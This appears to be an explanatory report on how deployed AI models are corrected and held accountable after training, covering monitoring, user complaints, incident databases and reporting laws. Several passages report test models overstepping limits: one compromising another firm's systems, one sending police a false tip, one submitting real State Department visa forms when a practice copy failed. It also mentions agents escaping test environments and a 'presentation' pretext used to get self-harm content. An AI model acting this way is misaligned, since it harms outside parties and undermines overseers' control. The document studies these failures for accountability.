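# How deployed AI models are corrected and held to account after training ends

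## What is lost when a model stops learning from feedback?

When companies train AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, software repeatedly adjusts each model in response to scores on its outputs. The adjustments stop when the company releases the model. Millions of people then use the same fixed model until the company replaces it, and if it gives somebody dangerous medical advice, the model does not change as a result.

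Correcting a released model therefore falls to people and institutions. Users complain, engineers search through records, outside auditors run tests, regulators demand reports, and the company may patch the product, take it out of service or train a new version. Accountability is a further question of whether anyone has to explain the failure and bear some consequence for it. How much these efforts have to make up for depends on how training responded to mistakes.

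### What training does with a mistake

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of a connection is called its weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model converts a user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word, so changing the weights changes those probabilities.

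Training feedback is any signal about a model's output that is used to change its weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the signal comes from existing text. The model predicts the next word, and the loss L measures how far off the prediction was. For each weight w, the software calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

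In post-training, the signal is closer to a judgement of the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the result can replace the human raters. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification.

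Training can correct a bad answer without anyone investigating why it was bad. A low score is enough, because the training calculation determines which weights contributed to the answer and by how much. Nobody has to file a complaint either, since the software scores every output it trains on. But the scores can be faulty. For example, a rater may reward an answer that sounds right but is wrong, and training then makes such answers more common.

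The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once frozen, a model's weights stay the same while it is in use. A company may collect users' feedback and train a new version on it, but the version those users are talking to doesn't learn from it. The post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that repeats an error on a customer's code after the customer has corrected it a hundred times.

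Once a model's weights are frozen, scores can no longer change them, but in ordinary use most answers are never scored anyway. A user who acts on a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong, and one who does may close the window without reporting it. Letting the weights change again would therefore not by itself restore the feedback the model had in training.

Continued learning would also carry risks. While the weights stay frozen, an outside tester's results hold until the next update. If the weights changed with each user's reaction, a model might learn that people who argue with a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and refuse less and less. Its skills and its refusals depend on the same weights, so new learning can erode either. Some systems do learn in use without a full retraining, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 post, this was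 still well in the future for the most advanced models.

### What a company can change without touching the weights

People seldom use a bare model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. In a deployed system of this kind a company can alter a good deal while the weights stay as they are:

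- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. Rewriting it takes minutes, though the model may follow the new wording unevenly.
- Filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it and block what they recognise as harmful.
- Tools, and the software around them, which let the model search the web, run code or act in other programs. Taking away a tool takes away a whole class of actions.
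- Memory and retrieved documents, meaning text that the system stores or looks up and then adds to the model's input.
- Product rules, which settle who may use the system, for how long and with which default settings.

A quick change outside the model's weights, such as a new filter, can serve as a mitigation by reducing a harm. But the tendency behind the harm stays in the weights, and may surface again through a phrasing that the filter does not recognise. Nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights as reliably as a company can delete a harmful document from the store its system searches.

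*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and divides responsibility among three parties. The company that made the model is responsible for its weights, the application developer for prompts, retrieval and guardrails, and the deploying organisation for policies and for deciding who may overrule the system. None of them has a complete view of the system. Since model makers also change weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, the system that a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later.

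A system can also get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that its answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), all three changed the product around the model and left its weights unchanged.

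The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes three changes that caused problems. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because some users were waiting too long and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results. It reversed that decision on 7 April. A caching change on 26 March contained a bug, and a restriction on prompts caused further problems. Anthropic had fixed everything by 20 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints described quite different symptoms. Examining only the model's weights would not have revealed any of these problems.

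### What a delay costs

Alignment research aims to make models act as their developers and users intend. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano analysed how much is lost through slow correction in situations he calls low-stakes, where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate and build on his argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

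A model receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected overall value if the model outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step. Let ρ (rho) be the most that the choice of a single output can change this value, and let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to step t in time for decision t + k, but no sooner.

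At step t, an aligned model would output y\*[t], while the real model outputs y[t]. Aligned behaviour from the start has value U[1](y\*[1]), and the real model ends up with U[T](y[T]). Because U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour after step t, an aligned output at the next step leaves the value unchanged, so U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]). The total shortfall, U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), is therefore the sum of U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all steps, since the intermediate terms cancel. Each term in the sum is the loss from a single decision and is at most ρ.

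A model that never improved could lose ρ on every decision, or ρT in total. If the model is retrained with the shortest delay, k = 1, a standard theorem about online learning (learning from decisions as they arise) limits the total loss to O(ρ√T), where O omits a constant factor. Christiano expects longer delays to work in essentially the same way, which gives O(ρk√T). Quadrupling the number of decisions then only doubles this bound, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

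After a harmful habit becomes apparent, the model makes k more decisions before a version trained on the evidence can replace it. Each decision can do at most ρ damage, so the total damage before the replacement is at most ρk. This bound is useful only if ρk is small relative to everything at stake. A developer can reduce ρk by limiting what one output can do or by shortening the delay. Because k is measured in decisions rather than days, it doubles when a company's traffic doubles, even if its engineers work as fast as before.

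Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and one in 100,000 of them is harmful. That makes 10 harmful conversations a day, so the same flaw causes 50 if the company fixes it after 5 days and 1,200 if it takes 120. The flaw need not come from carelessness, because a test of 10,000 such conversations before release would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a harmful one. If a filter stops nine in ten harmful conversations from day 5 onwards, while the company trains a new version that arrives on day 120, the total is 50 plus one a day for 115 days, or 165. In this example, a crude early fix prevents most of the harmful conversations that would have occurred by day 120.

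Real deployments fit the assumptions behind the bound poorly. Christiano assumes that developers can calculate U exactly (a "perfect objective"), but concedes that they cannot, since the facts that settle which decision was best may take years to emerge. Buhl and colleagues allow for feedback that misses some errors. If a fraction ε′ of outputs remains wrong after training, their bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term grows in proportion to T however short the delay, so fast retraining doesn't reduce the errors that feedback can't detect. All of a frozen model's errors accumulate in much the same way, in proportion to use, for as long as the model stays in service unchanged.

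The theorem also requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so steps downhill always lead towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano replies that a poor search for good weights handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory. This is a reasonable hunch, and he presents it only as a hunch.

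For harm after release, the most important assumption behind online learning's guarantees is that no single decision does something irreversible. Some alignment researchers object that online learning adds less safety than it seems to, because the model acting at each step is just the model trained so far, and retraining it after a catastrophe does not undo the catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, find the same gap in the theorems, which allow any number of harmful mistakes as long as the average loss per step goes to zero.

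They instead score a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting safely through each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a human mentor for help or is nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe. The need for help fades with time if the mentor's way of deciding is learnable and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that also pursue a reward. These learners follow an ordinary learning method most of the time and ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

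Such cases narrow the range of systems to which Christiano's bound applies, but they don't refute him, because his definition of low stakes excludes them. Plaut and colleagues count a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle as irreparable, and it is for the person hurt. Correcting the model afterward protects only people it might have harmed later.

### Frozen by degrees

The argument so far has treated training and deployment as two distinct states. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, points out that this distinction combines several properties that can vary separately. One is whether the model's weights change. Another is how much harm a mistake does, which depends on whether developers have sealed the model off from the world and whether they use its outputs for anything. A third is whether the inputs resemble those the model trained on, and how they drift over time.

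Many cases mix features of training and deployment. A company may keep fine-tuning a model after deploying it. A robot can wreck expensive hardware while it is still learning. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to answer questions using a web browser, was not sealed off from the world during training. In testing before release, the weights are frozen but mistakes do little harm. Jenner expects such mixtures to become more common, partly because developers will want to use powerful models before they have finished training them.

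Freezing is a matter of degree. A developer that ships a new version every two weeks, and rewrites the system prompt in between, runs a less frozen system than a manufacturer whose model sits unchanged in a hospital device for years. For the people affected, the important measure is correction latency, the time from the first harmful output to a change that stops such outputs. This is Christiano's k measured in days, except that any effective change counts, whether it is a filter or a new set of weights. A long latency is tolerable where mistakes do little harm. It becomes dangerous when a slowly updated system moves into a setting where each mistake does more harm, which can happen without any change to the system.

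### Who answers for the harm

Faster correction would not settle who is accountable for the harm done before a model is corrected. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because it does not oblige any particular forum to examine the information.

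Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely volunteering information, but he chooses a broad word that covers a damaged reputation as well as a fine. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the idea to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction.

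Accountability for a deployed model requires a record of what happened, a person or organisation that must answer for it, and a consequence. The model itself cannot be the one to answer, since it cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. A chatbot's answer may not exist anywhere after the user closes the window, and without a record the company cannot explain the answer to whoever is responsible for judging it. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that deployments routinely lack a named actor who answers, a traceable record of how an output came about, and a defined route to correction. They also note that much of the literature they reviewed is conceptual or relies on simulation, so the size of the gap in practice is uncertain.

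Correction and accountability can each happen without the other. A company may fix a fault quietly and answer to nobody, or it may pay a fine and leave the model unchanged. Kun's diagram of the process therefore has a separate stage after the sanction, in which the developer updates the AI. Kun compares the diagram with a seven-stage scheme for AI audits, which has no such stage.

### The steps that take training's place

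Where training needed a score and a calculation, a released model needs people to get through five steps.

1. Detect. Someone notices that an output was harmful. In the invented example, a reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations a day would come across a harmful one about every 100 days.
2. Report. The news reaches somebody with the power to act on it, who may work for a different company from the one that received the complaint.
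3. Diagnose. Engineers establish which part of the system produced the output. For Claude Code the answer was three parts at once.
4. Correct. The company applies a mitigation, puts an earlier version back into service (a rollback), takes the product or feature away (a withdrawal), or trains new weights (a model update).
5. Verify. Someone checks that the harmful outputs have stopped and that the fix has not made something else worse.

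The steps depend on one another. Even excellent engineers cannot fix a harm that nobody reported, and a prompt report does not help them if the company has not kept the records they need to work out the cause.

Three times measure how quickly a company responds to a failure. The detection time is when it learns of the failure, the mitigation time is when it first reduces the harm, and the disclosure time is when it tells those affected, an authority or the public. Suppose that in the invented example, counting from the first harmful conversation, the company reads its first complaint on day 3 (detection), switches on the filter on day 5 (mitigation), informs the public on day 30 (disclosure) and releases the new version on day 120. The correction latency is 120 days, because the filter still let one in ten cases through until then. The company could truthfully announce that it had acted within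 two days if it counted from the day it found out.

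## How do failures of a deployed model come to light?

A company can correct a released model only after somebody notices that it has done harm, and that person is often outside the company. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a common complaint there was that incidents surface too late and mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

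Failures are hard to detect partly because model makers and the organisations that use their models each see only part of a deployed system, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop them from looking at each other's data.

### What companies look for

Monitoring can mean anything from charting server speeds to having a person read conversations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into six kinds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in March as NIST AI 800-4. The paper draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 people from federal agencies, companies and universities.

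| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | A difficulty that practitioners or the literature named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable sets of right answers to compare live outputs with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are good and the system is transparent to people | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
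| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | Models that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Harms spread over thousands of people and invisible in any single case |

Performance metrics reveal a slow server immediately but not a fluent wrong answer, because the server delivers it as promptly as a right one and the software has no correct answer to compare it with. Workshop participants were also unsure what to do about an anomaly and who had the power to act on it. Human reviewers are expensive and struggle to keep up with a growing service, and reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy. These points come from workshop notes, so they show which problems practitioners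 encounter but not how common each one is. The workshop discussions gave more attention to how people use AI systems, and less to security, than the published literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected the human side.

OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists and other automated systems to search for content that may break its rules, and staff may review what the systems flag, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Such searches work best when the target is well defined. Hash-matching, one of the listed methods, can identify a known illegal image by its digital fingerprint. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for them, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Hash-matching can't detect bad medical advice in the same way,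 because there is no set of fingerprints for it.

OpenAI lists responses including warnings, account restrictions, blocks on sharing and the removal of forum posts. All of them act on users or content, so they don't change how the model answers other people. The company may also use what it finds to improve its models, but the system it describes is for enforcing rules.

Monitoring also misses problems that nobody thought to look for. In the summer of 2026, security researchers at OpenAI ran an evaluation with too few safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of those firms may have known and kept quiet, while others presumably had not searched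 their records for such incidents until the first case became public.

A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can barely monitor what the model does, because it runs on other people's machines. A participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that the company also can't take the model back.

### What happens to a user's complaint

Users can notice failures that no filter looks for, as Claude Code's customers did when their programming assistant got worse. But a teenager who asked for help with self-harm and got it is unlikely to report the failure. Participants in a NIST workshop expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to answer them. Other users don't know that they can report an output. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of how generative AI tools moderate content, found that the tools' policies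 lack detail on how to report outputs.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a campaign group then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested what a persistent user could get ChatGPT to produce. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers opened an account as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they questioned GPT-5 about suicide and self-harm, then about eating disorders in a separate chat. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes got an answer by saying that the request was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

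The next day the researchers picked the 20 answers they judged most harmful and reported each one through OpenAI's online form. They chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason, then the matching subcategory, and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. They received one reply, on 24 September, which did not identify the report it was answering. According to CCDH, it also did not address the harmful content, assure them that OpenAI would train the chatbot to avoid such answers, or suggest a next step.

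CCDH's account includes no response from OpenAI to these findings. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered them on 30 October, while the European Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under stricter EU rules. The Commission did so at the end of August 2026 and gave the service four months to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

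OpenAI may have read the reports it did not answer. It promises to tell people about enforcement only "as appropriate". For British users, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, sets a target of ten business days for reviewing a report and says the company follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share. CCDH's two weeks came to exactly ten business days. OpenAI may also have meant its single reply to cover all 20 reports, since they came from one account. The test covered only one company and two subjects. Still, after 20 reports, the user did not know whether the chatbot would give the same answers again.

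OpenAI's *Report Content* form seems better suited to a social network. It asks for links to the offending material where they are available, and the company's listed remedies restrict content or accounts. Unlike deleting a harmful post that others might have read later, deleting a chatbot's answer protects hardly anyone, because usually only one person has seen the answer and the model can write it again for someone else. For a complaint to serve as training feedback, the moderators would have to pass it on to the people who adjust the model or its filters.

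### Researchers, journalists, regulators and courts

Researchers can use an ordinary account to put the same questions to each new version and compare the answers, without waiting for someone to be harmed. OpenAI described GPT-5 as safer when it came out in August 2025. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU site on children's online safety, researchers then repeated the questions from *Fake Friend*, a CCDH study of the previous version, and found harmful content in 53 per cent of answers, up from 43 per cent. If the scoring was consistent, outsiders caught a regression, meaning a behaviour that an update made worse.

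In November 2026 CCDH tested the promises that OpenAI had since made about children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the group found 41 per cent of responses harmful, or 82 per cent when testers used simple tricks, and that the system almost never sent alerts to parents. CCDH deliberately chose dangerous subjects, so its percentages don't show how often real teenagers receive such answers. The missing alerts are stronger evidence of a failure, because OpenAI had said the system would send them.

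Someone with an ordinary user account can't see how a bank's internal assistant behaves, or what a chatbot tells one lonely person over several months. Outside auditors may see more if the company gives them access. Journalists learn of such cases when a victim, a relative or an employee comes forward, but they need a newsworthy story, so a small error repeated across a million tax questions probably won't make headlines the way a death linked to a chatbot does. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage".

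Regulators can demand information that reporters can only request, but they rely heavily on others to know what to demand, including companies with a legal duty to report. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities can order a service to act against illegal content or hand over information. OpenAI received no such orders in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. This is a narrow measure because much harmful advice is legal, but it suggests that such orders were not bringing ChatGPT's failures to light. In November 2026, the US state of Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children, and CCDH said its research was helping the state's case.

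Lawsuits can reveal private records. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. In its reply, the company cited his chat history, which it said showed ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). Each side in such a case has reason to quote the passages that help it, and the court examines one user's conversations, not the model's behaviour with everyone else. A lawsuit also comes after the harm has happened, and it requires somebody who suspects that the AI system played a part and has the means to sue.

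### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

Several public databases collect the cases that come to light in these ways. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on media reports, numbers each event. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, after 148 new entries in three months, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Atherton had counted 108 in the three months to the end of January. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor built on news articles. Its total rose from about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December.

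The OECD's total is about twelve times the other database's, largely because it counts different things. The OECD's recent entries include a lawsuit about training data and a study of AI agents in simulated environments. Published counts also differ for the same database and year. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 362 cases for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, while TechRound (2026) reports 346, of which 179 involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Figures for past years also change because contributors keep adding old cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes.

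According to Booth (2026), reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. It is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. But suppose that people use AI systems U times in a year, that a share h of those uses causes harm, and that a share d of the harmful cases ends up in a database. The database then gains

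N = U × h × d

entries. If use triples, editors record twice as large a share of the harm, and the systems become half as dangerous, N still triples. Working out h from N would require good figures for U and d, and the databases contain neither.

The recorded share d depends on what editors have time to look for. For the summer 2026 batch, Atherton searched back through local news in Kosovo, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries come from that search. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from February 2023. Atherton cautions against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

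The totals also mix failures with misuse. A fraudster's fake video, for example, may come from a model that did exactly what the user asked. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the harm as intentional in about half of incidents, and lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the systems involved. Atherton's batch has 27 entries about scams and impersonation, and 11 about chatbots that gave dangerous advice, fed delusions or exposed children to harmful content.

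According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is not evidence that AI has become less dangerous, because the share depends on how many articles are written about AI, not how often AI is used. Incident databases are more useful for showing that a kind of failure exists, which may help another company recognise it in its own product.

### How often the company finds out first

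Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study who detects failures and what happens next. They started with 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems. Removing scams, deliberate misuse, pure misinformation and copyright disputes left 480 incidents. Software searched the reports for keywords and compared each incident with nine provisions drawn from the EU's AI Act and data protection law and from NIST's voluntary risk framework.

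Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5 per cent. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. This fits the London experts' impression, but the database covers only failures that became public. If companies had found and quietly fixed 9,000 further failures over the same years, the database would look the same, but the companies' share of all detections would be 95 per cent.

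Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with this article, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest. They say internal monitoring plausibly contributes directly to better compliance, but warn that their data cannot establish a cause.

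The warning deserves more weight than the percentages. With only 24 internally detected incidents, reclassifying one moves the figure by about four points. The companies that detected them may also be better run in general. A failure that a company fixes quietly never reaches the database, so the few internal detections recorded there probably come from unusually open companies.

The coding adds a problem that the paper does not list among its limitations. To judge whether a company had complied with Article 72, the software looked for monitoring keywords and also at how the incident had come to light, so a company could count as compliant partly because it had detected the incident itself. This scoring rule could have produced much of the gap, even though chance is very unlikely to explain it (p < 0.001). "Compliance" is also a loose term here, because many of the incidents happened before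 the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

The findings on what happened after a failure came to light depend less on this comparison. In 57.5 per cent of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. The software again relied on keywords, so it might have counted a suspension where an article only reported critics demanding one. The percentage also doesn't show how long each system stayed in use after the first report of harm.

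## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Outsiders were the first to notice most of the publicly known failures of deployed AI systems, often long after the harm began. A legal duty to report is one way to alert someone with power over the company sooner. The European Union and California now impose such duties on developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. But these laws define reportable events so narrowly that most of the failures described so far would not qualify.

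### Reporting, sharing and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives. It usually happens before any harm. For example, a company that discovers a new way around its model's safeguards may warn its competitors. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

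Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. The information flows one way, and reporting is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage and repairing the system, which is done mainly by the company's engineers, lawyers and security staff.

A government that sets up a reporting office therefore still has to arrange for someone to fix the problems reported. The Forum warns that a mandate to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The second warning serves the members' interests, but it is plausible because a company's lawyers would have good reason to check every message before it went out.

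### The rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules apply to AI developers specifically, or soon will.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring | A "serious incident": a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Not yet in practice |
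| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a body such as the police; exempt from public records law | Since January 2026 |
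| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | The state government; exempt from public records law | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the AI Act has the most detailed procedure, but it applies to almost nothing yet. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Cars and medical devices also have separate reporting regimes.

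Once the article takes effect, a provider will have to report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and in any case within the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. This restriction can conflict with fast correction. A company that rewrites a system prompt on the first evening may stop the harm but lose the evidence, unless it has kept the old version and a log of what it did.

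Article 55 covers models rather than finished products. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The article doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The European Commission's code of practice gives developers who choose to sign it 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

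The American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
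- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the New York statute, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

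Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois' SB 315 has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as New York's law and essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. They conclude that none of the incidents in which AI agents have broken out of their test environments has clearly met that definition.

Under all these rules, the deadline is counted from when the company learns something, such as that an incident has happened or that its model was involved. Suppose a model does harm on day 0 and its developer finds out on day 60. New York's 72-hour deadline then falls on day 63 and California's 15-day deadline on day 75. The two deadlines are only 12 days apart, while neither law requires a report during the first 60 days. In one real case, Anthropic took about two months to notice that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.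 Reporting deadlines limit only the time between detection and disclosure, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never have to report an incident.

These reports also don't go to the people the system harmed. California's emergency office will publish only an annual summary, starting in 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. Other American laws sometimes require more openness. Merken and Scarcella (2026) point out in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leaked data and no loss to investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

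### What Washington asks for

Merken and Scarcella found that, in September 2026, no federal law generally required AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The White House was preparing a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, but it included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by models before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

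In October the administration began asking for reports after a minor incident at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what Anthropic had told the government. A model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. President Trump's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

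According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's leaders added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet at their first formal meeting, on 15 October, they discussed no new laws or rules. The demand set no fine, but a developer that ignored it would risk angering the administration, which may matter a great deal to a company with government contracts.

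At that meeting the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). A month later Michael was still describing progress on national reporting standards, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord that AI executives had signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions one goal, hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month.

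The day after the October meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which protects civilian computer networks) published more precise guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Three concern reporting: developers should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Others cover preparation, detection, preserving evidence, and checking containment before an agent resumes work.

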